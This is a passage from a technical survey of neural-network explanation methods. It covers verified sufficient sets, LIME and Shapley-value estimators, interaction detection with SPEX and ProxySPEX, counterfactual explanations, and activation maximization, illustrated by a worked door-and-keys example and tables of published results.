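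FaVeX also lets the unknown variables change in later tests. This widens the search for counterexamples, but a variable marked counterfactual may then matter only when the unknown variables also change. Suppose the verifier runs out of time on the key $x_3$ in the original door. FaVeX marks $x_3$ as unknown and leaves it free while testing $x_2$. The door can now shut, so $x_2$ becomes counterfactual, as does the badge. The explanation contains all three items, although $\{1,2\}$ is sufficient. The counterfactual and unknown variables together are still a sufficient set, but it may not be minimal.

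In practice the sets grew very little. On MNIST with the largest network, ordinary deletion took 14,318 seconds per image, about four hours, and returned 452 pixels without finding any counterexamples. The three-way version took 4,447 seconds and returned 457 pixels, of which 207 were counterfactual and 249 unknown.

FaVeX is also faster because consecutive verifier queries are similar, so it can reuse parts of earlier proofs. It also starts each search for a counterexample from the most promising input of the previous search, varying only the newly freed pixel. On small networks, it ran up to 16 times faster than block-by-block deletion in the style of VeriX+. On the two larger networks, it was at most about twice as fast, and reusing proofs no longer helped.

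These are its average results on MNIST. "Activations" are the network's non-linear units. The last two counts are approximate because they were computed for slightly larger images.

| Activations | $\varepsilon$ | Explanation type | Images | Pixels in set | Share of image | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | ordinary | 100 | 71 | 9% | 21 s |
| 100 | 0.20 | ordinary | 100 | 83 | 11% | 48 s |
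| 24,600 | 0.25 | three-way | 10 | 255 | 32% | 613 s |
| 230,000 | 0.25 | three-way | 3 | 457 | 58% | 4,447 s |

The time rises about 200-fold, but $\varepsilon$, the type of explanation, the training method and the time limit per question change along with network size. The last row also averages only three images. The input dimension is 784 throughout, so the table doesn't show how the method scales with $d$.

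### Whether so large a set explains anything

A set that covers 58 per cent of a small digit image is hard to interpret as a reason for the prediction. On CIFAR-10, the largest network needed 733 of 1,024 pixels, or 72 per cent. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* describes an ordinary explanation of one digit as too large to be meaningful and argues that the counterfactual pixels are the informative part. For that digit, they cover a small area and suggest how it could turn into another digit. On average, though, they make up about a quarter of the image for the largest MNIST network, and a user would have to trust that the unknown pixels matter less.

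Wu and colleagues defend sets that look too large. Their explanation of a handwritten "2" includes black background pixels as well as the white stroke. They suggest that the prediction depends on certain pixels on the left and in the middle not being white, since otherwise the digit might be a 0 or a 3. A person asked to justify the label would probably mention only the stroke, so the extra pixels can be faithful even though they look implausible. This is a good argument for including some background, but it is less convincing for a set that covers most of the image, because the set doesn't show which pixels rule out which digit.

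The "free" pixels can also change only slightly. In the CIFAR-10 test with the largest network, each could change by at most 16/255, about 6 per cent of the brightness range. FAME's MNIST tests allowed 5 per cent. The verifier proved that no combination of these changes could alter the prediction, but it did not prove that the prediction would stay the same if the free pixels were blacked out. A mask shows what happens when whole regions are removed, but only for the fills someone tried. A verified set with a small $\varepsilon$ is therefore better at explaining why a prediction resists small changes than at showing which parts of the picture the network needs.

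## Fitting a simpler function to the model

A verified set doesn't show how much each variable matters. Fitting a simple surrogate function to the model's outputs on many altered copies of the input gives a numerical estimate for every variable. The estimates aren't proven correct, but the method works for any model that someone can run.

In this section, $f(S)$ is the output when the variables in the set $S$ keep their actual values and the others take their reference values.

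### LIME

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, draws random sets of variables to keep, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a linear function by weighted least squares:

$$\min_{c_0,\,c}\; \sum_S \pi(S)\Big(f(S) - c_0 - \sum_{i \in S} c_i\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |c_i| .$$

The coefficients $c_i$ are the attribution. The weight $\pi(S)$ falls exponentially as the altered copy gets further from the original, so the fit is most accurate near the input. The last term, the LASSO penalty, keeps the fit sparse. For photographs, the variables are usually superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.

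The door in the example opens with the badge $x_1$ and at least one of the keys $x_2$ and $x_3$. If all eight combinations get equal weight and there is no penalty, the coefficients are 3/4 for the badge and 1/4 for each key, and the intercept $c_0$ is −1/4. Each coefficient is the average output with the item minus the average output without it. The door opens in three of the four combinations that include the badge and in none of the others, which gives 3/4. It opens in two of the four combinations that include a particular key and in one of the four that don't, which gives 1/4.

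| Items present | Output | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 1 | 1 |
| badge and one key | 1 | 0.75 |
| badge alone | 0 | 0.5 |
| both keys | 0 | 0.25 |
| one key | 0 | 0 |
| nothing | 0 | −0.25 |

The variance of the output is 15/64, and the fit leaves an average squared error of 4/64, so the fit explains 73 per cent of the variance. Its largest error is for the badge alone, where it predicts an output of 1/2.

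This answer depends on the user's settings. If each removed item divides a copy's weight by nine, the coefficients become 0.99, 0.09 and 0.09, which are close to the gradient $(1, 0, 0)$, and the keys seem to hardly matter. If we return to equal weights of 1/8 and add a penalty with $\lambda = 1/8$, the coefficients of both keys drop to zero and the badge's coefficient shrinks to 1/2.

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, found that the best penalty depends on the image, so one fixed penalty for a whole dataset will be wrong for many of its images. They computed six versions of LIME, using two ways of segmenting the image and three penalty strengths, and let an optimizer choose each version's weight in the combined explanation. The strongly penalized versions got significantly more weight when the object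 filled less than a fifth of the photograph than when it filled over 60 per cent.

### Kernel SHAP and Shapley values

Shapley values come from a different question, which is how to divide the total change in output among the variables. Suppose the three items arrive at the door one at a time in random order. An item's Shapley value is the average change in output at the moment it arrives. In four of the six possible orders, at least one key arrives before the badge, so the badge opens the door. In the other two the badge comes first and the next key opens it, once for each key. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. In general,

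$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)}{\binom{d-1}{|S|}} .$$

Shapley values are the only scores with all four of these properties: a variable that never changes the output gets zero, interchangeable variables get equal scores, the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores, and all the scores add up to the total change in output. Shapley values are still misleading for some Boolean functions, as a later section shows.

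Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses the fact that Shapley values also solve a least-squares problem:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{0<|S|<d} \frac{1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)} \Big(\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i - \big(f(S) - f(\varnothing)\big)\Big)^2,$$

where the scores must add up to $f(\text{all}) - f(\varnothing)$. This looks much like LIME without its penalty. The differences are that the fit must be exact for the complete input and the empty one, and that the weights favour sets that keep very few or nearly all of the variables.

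With three variables, all six intermediate sets get the same weight. The two keys must have equal scores, so the scores are $(1-2b, b, b)$. The squared errors add up to $(1-2b)^2 + 8b^2$, which is smallest at $b = 1/6$. The resulting scores are the same as those from the random arrivals.

The coefficients of the uniform fit are average effects, so they need not add up to the total change in the output. Here they add up to 5/4, although the output can only change by 1. Shapley values do add up to the total change, but they predict the output less well. Used as the coefficients of a linear function over the eight combinations, they explain 64 per cent of the variance, compared with 73 per cent for the uniform fit.

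### How the perturbation selects the explanation

Yeh and colleagues' infidelity, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual drops in output, links these methods to several others. For a random perturbation $I$, Yeh and colleagues derive the explanation that minimizes it. Their formula simplifies to

$$\Phi^* = \big(\mathbb{E}[I I^\top]\big)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x) - f(x - I))\big].$$

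This is the standard solution of a least-squares regression, with the perturbation as the predictor and the drop in output as the response. Changing the distribution of $I$ changes the data in the regression, so it changes the answer:

| Perturbation | Explanation with the lowest infidelity | Door example |
|---|---|---|
| a tiny change to one variable at a time | gradient | (1, 0, 0) |
| removing one variable at a time | drop caused by each removal | (1, 0, 0) |
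| removing everything at once | any scores that add up to the total drop | (1, 0, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and many others |
| removing random subsets, all equally likely | linear fit that is exact at the original input | (3/4, 1/4, 1/4) |
| removing random subsets with Kernel SHAP's weights | Shapley values | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) |

Scores that add up to the total drop satisfy "completeness", as Integrated Gradients scores do. Completeness alone is a weak requirement, since a single perturbation can't determine three scores. In the last row, Kernel SHAP gives infinite weight to removing everything, which forces the scores to add up to 1. Without that removal, the best scores would be (0.8, 0.3, 0.3).

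Yeh and colleagues also designed new explanations by choosing perturbations. One minimizes infidelity for the removal of square patches. Its infidelity was 0.04 on ImageNet, compared with 0.24 for Integrated Gradients and 0.15 for guided backpropagation, and 0.46 on MNIST, compared with 1.20 for Kernel SHAP. The test also removed square patches, so the new method was bound to do well.

An experiment with people gives some independent evidence. It used pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and two trained networks, one that relied on the image and one that relied on the caption. Sixteen participants saw explanations and guessed which half the network used. They were right 88 per cent of the time with the infidelity-minimizing explanation and between 47 and 53 per cent with three gradient-based ones. But the perturbation removed the left or right half of the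 picture, so it matched the question exactly. An investigator who didn't already suspect the caption would have had no reason to choose that perturbation.

### Combining existing attributions

Minimizing infidelity directly requires estimating $d$ scores. Decker and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by computing $k$ attributions with existing methods and searching only for their best weighted average, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. This is a quadratic problem in which every local optimum is global, and standard software solves it quickly.

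They prove that the infidelity of an average of explanations equals the average of their infidelities minus a term for how much the explanations differ. In the door example, the gradient $(1,0,0)$ and the equal split $(1/3,1/3,1/3)$ each have an infidelity of 1/8 when all eight removals are equally likely. Averaging them gives the Shapley values, $(2/3, 1/6, 1/6)$, and lowers the infidelity to 1/12. No mixture of the two can reach the minimum of 1/16, because the scores in any mixture add up to 1 and the best scores add up to 5/4.

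A second theorem covers weights estimated from a sample of $N$ perturbations. With high probability, the resulting mixture is worse than the best possible one by at most an amount that shrinks like $\sqrt{\log k / N}$. The bound depends on the number of methods $k$ and not directly on $d$, but its constant grows with the size of the perturbations.

Decker and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with five networks and seven attribution methods, using 50 perturbations to choose the weights and 200 new ones to measure the result. The combination's infidelity was 7 to 13 per cent lower than that of the best single method. The gain didn't carry over fully to ROAD, the test by Rong and colleagues that removes pixels and fills the gaps from their neighbours. On a ResNet18, the combination optimized for infidelity did worse on ROAD than guided backpropagation alone with 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the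 pixels removed. A combination optimized for stability under small changes to the input had the best ROAD scores. The method also has any weakness shared by all the attribution methods it combines.

### Too few samples to find the best fit

A linear explanation can be wrong for two reasons. The sample of altered copies may be too small to find the best linear function, and even the best linear function may not match the model's behavior. More computation reduces only the first error.

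Kernel SHAP has $2^d$ sets to choose from and can run the model on only a few of them. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) studies which sets to draw. Kernel SHAP draws each set with probability proportional to its weight in the regression. With 100 variables, it draws a set of size 1 about 25 times as often as a set of size 50. This rule is plausible but only a heuristic.

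A better-founded rule from statistics is to sample each row of a large regression in proportion to its leverage, which measures how much the fit depends on that row. Computing leverage normally requires going through all the rows, but Musco and Witter proved that here the row for a set $S$ has leverage $1/\binom{d}{|S|}$. Their method, Leverage SHAP, therefore picks a set size uniformly from 1 to $d-1$ and then draws a random set of that size. It also includes the complement of each set it draws.

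Their guarantee concerns the sum of squared errors in Kernel SHAP's regression, which we can call $R$. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, Leverage SHAP needs on the order of

$$d \log(d/\delta) + \frac{d}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

model runs on average. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its estimate $\tilde\phi$ satisfies $R(\tilde\phi) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,R(\phi)$, where $\phi$ are the true Shapley values. For fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the number of runs grows like $d \log d$ instead of $2^d$.

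This guarantees that the estimate fits nearly as well as the true values, which is not the same as being close to them. Musco and Witter derive a second bound for closeness:

$$\sum_i (\tilde\phi_i - \phi_i)^2 \le \varepsilon\,\gamma \sum_i \phi_i^2 .$$

Here $\gamma$ compares the squared error of the best fit with the part of the fit that comes from differences between the Shapley values. A purely additive model has $\gamma = 0$. For the door, $\gamma = 2$, because the keys interact. On the four smallest datasets in the paper, the median $\gamma$ was between 0.14 and 0.40. In simulations, the error of every regression-based estimator rose with $\gamma$.

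An efficient algorithm can't be expected to estimate every Shapley value to within a constant factor, because it would have to identify which values are zero. If a function is zero everywhere except possibly on one hidden set, deciding whether its Shapley values are zero means finding out whether that set exists, which is NP-hard even when the function is available as a circuit.

The reported 50 per cent reduction in error comes from tests on eight tabular datasets. The models were all collections of 100 shallow decision trees rather than neural networks, because exact Shapley values are easy to compute for trees. The table shows the average squared error relative to the squared size of the true values, with ten model runs per variable. Adult has 12 variables, and the other two datasets in the table have more.

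| Method | Adult | NHANES | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, basic | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.118 |
| Kernel SHAP with complements | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.026 |
| Kernel SHAP, optimized library version | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.023 |
| Leverage SHAP without complements | 0.043 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.014 |

The 50 per cent figure compares Leverage SHAP with the optimized library version, averaged over datasets and sample sizes. On the four datasets with the most variables, the reduction was between about 25 and 50 per cent. Basic Kernel SHAP improves far more from drawing complements than from switching to leverage sampling. The tested version of Leverage SHAP also fixes the number of sets of each size, which the proof doesn't strictly cover. Chen and colleagues (2025) later proved guarantees for Kernel SHAP too.

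Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* that many estimators of Shapley values, including regressions like Kernel SHAP, have the same leading error term. Each behaves as if it took the easily computed Shapley values of some simpler function $h$ and used random samples only to correct for the difference $f - h$. The leading part of the squared error is the variance of the weighted difference divided by the number of samples. Their estimator, EASE, uses a first batch of model runs to learn a good $h$ and a good sampling rule, then draws a second batch. It had lower error than existing estimators for the same number of runs.

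The two kinds of error are therefore connected. Whatever the simple function can't express also makes the estimate noisier.

### Interactions that a linear fit misses

Even with unlimited samples, the uniform fit to the door explains only 73 per cent of the variance. The remaining variance depends on combinations of items, and a linear function has no terms for them.

Explanations of language models often concern long contexts. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) traces a model's answer to passages in its context. It repeatedly removes random passages, records how likely the model is to produce its original answer without them, and fits a sparse linear function to the results with LASSO. LASSO suits this task because an answer usually depends on few passages, and fitting a sparse function takes fewer samples than fitting a dense one.

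When an answer depends on two passages, the uniform linear fit gives each a coefficient of 1/2, whether the model needs both passages or either one is enough because they repeat the same fact. Only the intercept differs. It is −1/4 when the model needs both and 1/4 when either is enough. A reader who sees only the coefficients therefore can't tell whether deleting one passage would change the answer.

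Adding a term for every combination solves this for short inputs, but a 1,000-word input has about 166 million combinations of three words alone. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of the same name that finds the few important combinations without listing them all.

SPEX starts by writing the model's output as a sum over sets of variables:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} F(T)\,(-1)^{|S \cap T|} .$$

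This is a Fourier transform for functions of yes-or-no variables. The term for $T$ changes sign whenever a variable in $T$ is added or removed, and $F(T)$ measures how strongly the output follows that pattern. When every mask is equally likely, the squared coefficient of each non-empty set is its pattern's contribution to the variance. In the door example, the badge contributes 9/15 of the variance, and each of the six other non-empty sets contributes 1/15. The single items together contribute 11/15, which is the 73 per cent captured by the linear fit. Adding the three pairs raises this to 14/15, and the triple contributes the remaining 1/15.

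The door's rule has eight coefficients, all non-zero, so it is not sparse on its own. If 997 irrelevant words were added to the input, the rule would still have only eight non-zero coefficients, but out of $2^{1000}$. SPEX relies on this kind of sparsity.

It finds the large coefficients in three steps. First, it takes eight random on-off patterns over the words and combines them in every possible way, which gives 256 masks. Transforming the 256 outputs produces 256 totals, each the sum of a huge number of true coefficients. If only a few coefficients are large, many of these totals contain just one large coefficient.

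Second, SPEX must find which set $T$ that coefficient belongs to. Suppose we repeat all 256 runs with one word switched in every mask, from kept to removed or the reverse. If the word belongs to $T$, the total changes sign. Switching the words one at a time would take 1,000 repetitions. SPEX instead switches groups of words chosen according to a BCH code, a scheme for correcting errors in digital messages. The number of repetitions then grows only with the logarithm of $d$, and SPEX can identify $T$ even if noise has flipped some of the signs.

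Third, SPEX subtracts each coefficient it has found from the other totals that contain it. It builds the totals three times from different random patterns. After the subtraction, a total that held two large coefficients may hold only one, and the search can continue.

SPEX needs many model runs, but the number grows slowly with the number of input variables. At the main setting, it used 21,504 runs for inputs of 12 to 36 variables and 43,008 for inputs of about 1,000 to 2,000. Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness by $R^2$, the share of variance explained, on 10,000 new random masks for each input. They used a small sentiment classifier for film reviews and a three-billion-parameter Llama model for two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP.

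| Input | SPEX | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |

A negative score means the predictions were less accurate than always guessing the average output. Shapley values have to add up to the change in output for the complete input, which can make them poor predictors for a half-masked one, so the negative scores don't mean that Kernel SHAP failed at its own task. For short inputs, methods that list every combination did about as well as SPEX, so SPEX's main advantage is that it still runs on long inputs. For the longest reviews, SPEX kept an average of 82 coefficients, far fewer than the number of words.

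A random mask removes about half the words, so these scores describe how the model reacts to badly damaged text. Kang and colleagues also tested removing only the few words or sentences that each method ranked as most influential. On long inputs, removing SPEX's selections changed the output more than removing those of the linear methods.

One of their case studies tests an explanation by editing the prompt. It uses a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so pulling the lever is pointless. A small Llama model answered correctly only 11.8 per cent of the time. The prompt ended with a remark that pulling the lever might cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched". This remark should make the right answer easier, but SPEX gave many of its words negative scores. Deleting it raised accuracy to 20.8 per cent, as those scores suggested.

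### Using decision trees to find interactions

Tens of thousands of runs are practical for a small classifier but rarely for a large language model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number by assuming more about the interactions. They noticed that when a combination of variables is important, smaller combinations within it usually are too. If three words matter together, for example, pairs of them tend to matter as well. In 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, they took the sets of variables with the largest coefficients, removed one variable at a time from each set, and checked whether the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest. On average, it was over 80 per cent of the time. They checked this only on functions that SPEX had recovered with an $R^2$ above 0.9, so the figure may be lower for functions that are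 harder to recover.

ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. These are small decision trees added one after another, each correcting the errors of the sum so far. A tree that branches first on the badge and then on a key contains their interaction. ProxySPEX computes each tree's Fourier coefficients exactly from its branches, without running the model again. It keeps only the largest coefficients, and about 200 were enough in the tests.

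The number of masks was between 2 and 8 times $d \log_2 d$, or roughly 5,000 to 20,000 for a 300-word review. ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. Fitting the trees also takes time, so the total time fell by less, about threefold for the sentiment classifier and fivefold for CLIP. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX's $R^2$ was about 15 to 25 per cent higher than a LASSO fit's, the kind of function ContextCite uses. With so few runs, SPEX often did worse than LASSO.

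The variables can also be parts of the network. Butler and colleagues used 96 attention heads, the units that pass information between tokens, as variables. They measured a Llama model's accuracy on history questions with random subsets of these heads switched off, then used the fitted functions to decide which heads to keep. The heads chosen with ProxySPEX preserved more accuracy on new questions than those chosen with LASSO. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for more of the effect in later layers. Such an explanation still shows only what happens when components are missing.

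Both methods depend on their assumptions about structure. If a model has too many large coefficients, most of SPEX's totals contain several, the code can't identify any of them, and the method can fail. ProxySPEX has trouble even with some sparse functions. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two words is present. Neither word has any effect on average, so a tree gains nothing by splitting on either first. Butler and colleagues simulated a function made of ten random five-variable interactions with no smaller ones, and the trees fitted it poorly. A user can detect either failure by checking $R^2$ on masks that the method hasn't used. With an $R^2$ of 0.55, as on the longest DROP passages, nearly half the variation in the model's output remains unexplained, and the interactions on the list may not be the ones that matter most.

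## Optimizing the input itself

A surrogate summarizes how the model responds to thousands of altered inputs, but a single altered input, found by optimizing $x$ itself, can also serve as an explanation. It may be the nearest input with a different prediction (a counterfactual explanation), an input that maximizes an output or an internal unit's activation (activation maximization), or the input with the least information that still gets the original prediction (input simplification).

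### The nearest input with a different prediction

A rejected loan applicant might learn that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have led to an offer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, recommended explanations of this form because applicants can act on them or contest them without understanding the model. For a desired output $y'$, they solve

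$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + \operatorname{dist}(x, x').$$

In practice, they fix $\lambda$ and adjust $x'$ by gradient descent. If the output is still too far from $y'$, they raise $\lambda$ and repeat. Because any one run can stop at a local optimum, they run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can be useful too, since the nearest counterfactual may involve something the applicant can't change. In the door example, the nearest counterfactual removes the badge, and a more distant one removes both keys.

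### How the distance measure decides the sparsity

Suppose a linear score $w \cdot x + b$ equals $s > 0$. A change $\delta$ to $x$ brings the score to zero if $w \cdot \delta = -s$. Many changes satisfy this equation, and the distance measure determines which one is smallest.

With Euclidean distance, any part of $\delta$ at right angles to $w$ adds length without affecting the score. The best change therefore points directly against $w$:

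$$\delta = -\frac{s}{\lVert w \rVert_2^2}\, w .$$

Moving variable $i$ by one unit adds 1 to the sum of absolute changes and changes the score by $|w_i|$. The smallest sum that changes the score by $s$ therefore comes from moving only the variable with the largest $|w_i|$, by $s / \max_i |w_i|$. If several variables tie for the largest $|w_i|$, they can share the change, but moving one of them is enough.

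With the largest single change, once one variable has moved by $t$, every other variable can also move by $t$ at no extra cost. All the variables with non-zero weights therefore move by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the score:

$$\delta_i = -\,t\,\operatorname{sign}(w_i), \qquad t = \frac{s}{\sum_j |w_j|}.$$

For $w = (3, 2, 1)$ and $s = 6$, the results are:

| Distance measure | Smallest change | Variables changed |
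|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (−1.29, −0.86, −0.43) | 3 |
| Sum of absolute changes | (−2, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Largest single change | (−1, −1, −1) | 3 |

The model and the input are the same in every row, so a counterfactual that changes only one variable is not evidence that the model relies on only one variable.

The result also depends on the variables' units. Wachter and colleagues recommend summing the absolute changes after dividing each by the variable's median absolute deviation, a measure of its typical variation in the data. For a linear score, the variable chosen is then the one with the largest product of weight and typical variation.

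They compared distance measures on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score (LSAT) and their race. The search looked for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. These are the results for one Black student whose predicted grade was below average:

| Distance measure | Grade average | LSAT | Race |
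|---|---|---|---|
| (original data) | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Euclidean | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Euclidean, scaled by standard deviation | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Sum of absolute changes, scaled | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

The unscaled distance counts one grade point as equal to one exam point, although exam scores vary far more. Its counterfactual therefore includes a grade average that no student has. The other two counterfactuals are believable, and the last is the sparsest.

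All three counterfactuals change the student's race, which shows that the prediction depends on race. But a variable may still matter even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, although the same network scored those students.

### Counting the changes to a typical case

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, count the changed variables directly. Their Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) is for models of tabular data with a yes-or-no prediction. The reference $r$ is a typical case with the opposite prediction, such as the average accepted applicant, and each variable can only keep its actual value or take its reference value. If $f(S)$ is again the prediction when only the variables in $S$ keep their actual values, and the original prediction is 1, then

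$$\text{SEV}^- = \min\{|A| : f(\text{all} \setminus A) = 0\}, \qquad \text{SEV}^+ = \min\{|S| : f(S) = 1\}.$$

SEV⁻ is the smallest number of features that must be set to their reference values to change the prediction. SEV⁺ is the smallest number of features that must keep their actual values to produce the prediction when all others are at their reference values. For the door with an all-zero reference, SEV⁻ is 1 (removing the badge) and SEV⁺ is 2 (the badge and one key). A restricted version forbids changes to variables such as age. If the badge can't be removed, SEV⁻ rises from 1 to 2 because both keys must be removed instead.

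The SEV algorithm tries all single variables, then all pairs, and so on until the prediction flips. With 20 variables, there are only 210 sets of one or two. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 11 billion pairs of numbers, and a single number in an image means little, so SEV is better suited to tabular data than to images.

Sun and colleagues trained four kinds of model on a German credit dataset with 20 variables. The average SEV⁻ was between 1.3 and 1.7 and the average SEV⁺ between 1.0 and 1.1, although three of the models could use all 20 variables. A dense model can therefore have short explanations for most of its individual decisions. Explanations were longer on home-equity credit data, where a model made of decision trees had an average SEV⁻ of about 4.

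They also compared SEV⁻ with DiCE, an existing counterfactual search, on a model that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. For a 23-year-old man, DiCE found that raising his juvenile crimes from 1 to 5 would change the prediction to "won't reoffend". SEV⁻ instead lowered his prior crimes from 2 to 1. Sun and colleagues call the DiCE result nonsensical. It is nonsensical as advice, but if the model does respond this way, the explanation is accurate, and the model's developer would want to know. SEV⁻ would miss this defect because it only tests changes that bring features closer to the reference.

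When Sun and colleagues ruled out changes to age and sex, no permitted change could flip 34 per cent of a linear model's predictions. Training the model with a penalty on high SEV reduced this share to 3 per cent, while accuracy fell from 68 to 65 per cent. This replaces the original model rather than explaining it, as does the smoother activation function that Mehrpanah and colleagues tried. Sun and colleagues also warn that restricting which variables can change may hide a model's biases.

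### True of the model, useless to the reader

For images, the nearest counterfactual is often an adversarial example. Wachter and colleagues point out that DeepFool, a method for attacking image classifiers, looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, so its result is "a counterfactual by a different name". The linear case suggests why the changes can be so small. When every variable moves by $s/\sum_j |w_j|$, each additional pixel with a non-zero weight reduces the change needed per pixel. The counterexamples that verifiers return while testing sufficient sets can also look like adversarial examples.

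Suppose adding a faint speckle to a photograph changes a network's label from "robin" to "toaster". The statement "with this speckle, the label would have been toaster" is exactly true of $f$, and it shows that the prediction is fragile. But the two photographs look the same to a reader, so comparing them doesn't reveal which visible features led to the label. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual has to come from a "possible world" as well as being close to the original. In 2017 they thought more research was needed before counterfactuals could reliably explain image classifications.

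People may not even want counterfactuals that are close to the original input. Sun and colleagues cite experiments by Delaney and colleagues in which people made their own counterfactuals. These looked like typical members of the other class and were not near the model's decision boundary.

### Keeping the image realistic

Most recent methods for images restrict the search with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in small steps. DiME, the first of these methods, adds noise to the photograph and then removes it step by step, using the classifier's gradient to push each step towards the target class. The diffusion model tends to remove changes that look like noise, because it was trained to remove noise.

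The classifier learned from clean images, but the image is noisy during most of the search. DiME runs the remaining denoising steps each time it needs a clean image, which is slow. FastDiME estimates the clean image in one step, which is faster but less accurate. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* that relying on classifiers of noisy images makes diffusion methods fragile. Their generator has an internal layer of concepts that users can switch on and off.

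Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, keep the noise at one level instead of gradually reducing it. FiRe mixes the photograph with noise once and then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the classifier's gradient on the current clean image, find the most sensitive pixels, and keep their largest connected region, slightly enlarged, as a mask.
2. Compute a loss that rewards the target class and penalizes visible differences from the original.
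3. Adjust the noisy image to reduce this loss, but only inside the current mask and the earlier ones.
4. Predict a clean image from the noisy one in a single step, and restore the original photograph outside the current mask.
5. Stop if the classifier gives the target class a high enough probability.

The adjustments shrink as the target probability nears the threshold, so easy images don't change more than necessary. Zeng and colleagues tested FiRe on photographs of faces and chest X-rays. FiRe produced 1,000 counterfactuals for a smile classifier in 6.4 minutes. That is about three times as fast as *MaskDiME* (2026), the strongest recent method, which also uses masks from the classifier's gradients. FiRe's images were also the most realistic by the standard measure, which compares the statistics of generated and real images.

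A realistic edit is not necessarily a faithful explanation, though. FiRe's edits also look compact partly because each mask is designed to be one connected region, so a compact edit doesn't show that the classifier relies on only one part of the face.

### Separating the classifier from the generator

A generator can also add changes that aren't needed to change the classifier's prediction. For example, suppose a smile classifier uses only the mouth. A generator trained on faces has learned that smiling people also narrow their eyes, so its counterfactual changes the eyes too, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses them. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), a paper on activation maximization, raises the same objection to generators, which is that nobody can tell which parts of the image come from the network under study.

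One check is to undo the changes piece by piece and run the classifier after each step. If restoring the original eyes does not change the new prediction, that change was unnecessary. *DocVCE* (2025), a method for scanned documents, similarly refines the diffusion model's counterfactual patch by patch to keep only the necessary changes.

The result depends on the order in which the check undoes the changes, as it did for greedy deletion. Suppose that, in the door records, people carry either all three items or none, so a realistic counterfactual removes all three. If the check puts the keys back first, the door stays shut, and the check ends with removing the badge as the only necessary change. If it puts the badge back first, the door also stays shut, and the check ends with both keys missing. Both answers are correct but incomplete.

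The same reasoning suggests two further comparisons. The first is to run the generator with the same noise and mask but without the classifier's gradient, which shows the changes it makes on its own. The second is to make the suggested change to the real photograph by hand, as Fong and Vedaldi did when they blurred the spoon, which removes the generator from the test. Only the second shows directly that the classifier responds to the feature a reader sees.

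### Driving a unit as high as possible

Activation maximization explains what a unit responds to in general, not why the network made a particular prediction. For a unit with activation $a(x)$, the basic procedure starts from random noise and repeats the update

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) compares this with training a network, except that the input changes and the weights don't. The result is at best a local maximum.

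Without a limit on $x$, a linear unit $w \cdot x$ has no maximum. If each pixel must stay between 0 and 1, the best input sets every pixel with a positive weight to 1 and every pixel with a negative weight to 0, which rarely looks like a photograph. Researchers therefore add constraints. *SALVE* (2025) penalizes large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels, and randomly transforms the image at every step so that the pattern can't depend on exact positions. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) describes another method, MACO, which treats the image as a sum of waves. MACO fixes the strength of each wave and optimizes only the phases, which determine where the waves' peaks fall.

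The optimum can still be far from any natural input. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the technique to a model that predicts brain activity. The optimized image activated the model's face-selective area about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did. The paper warns that this doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

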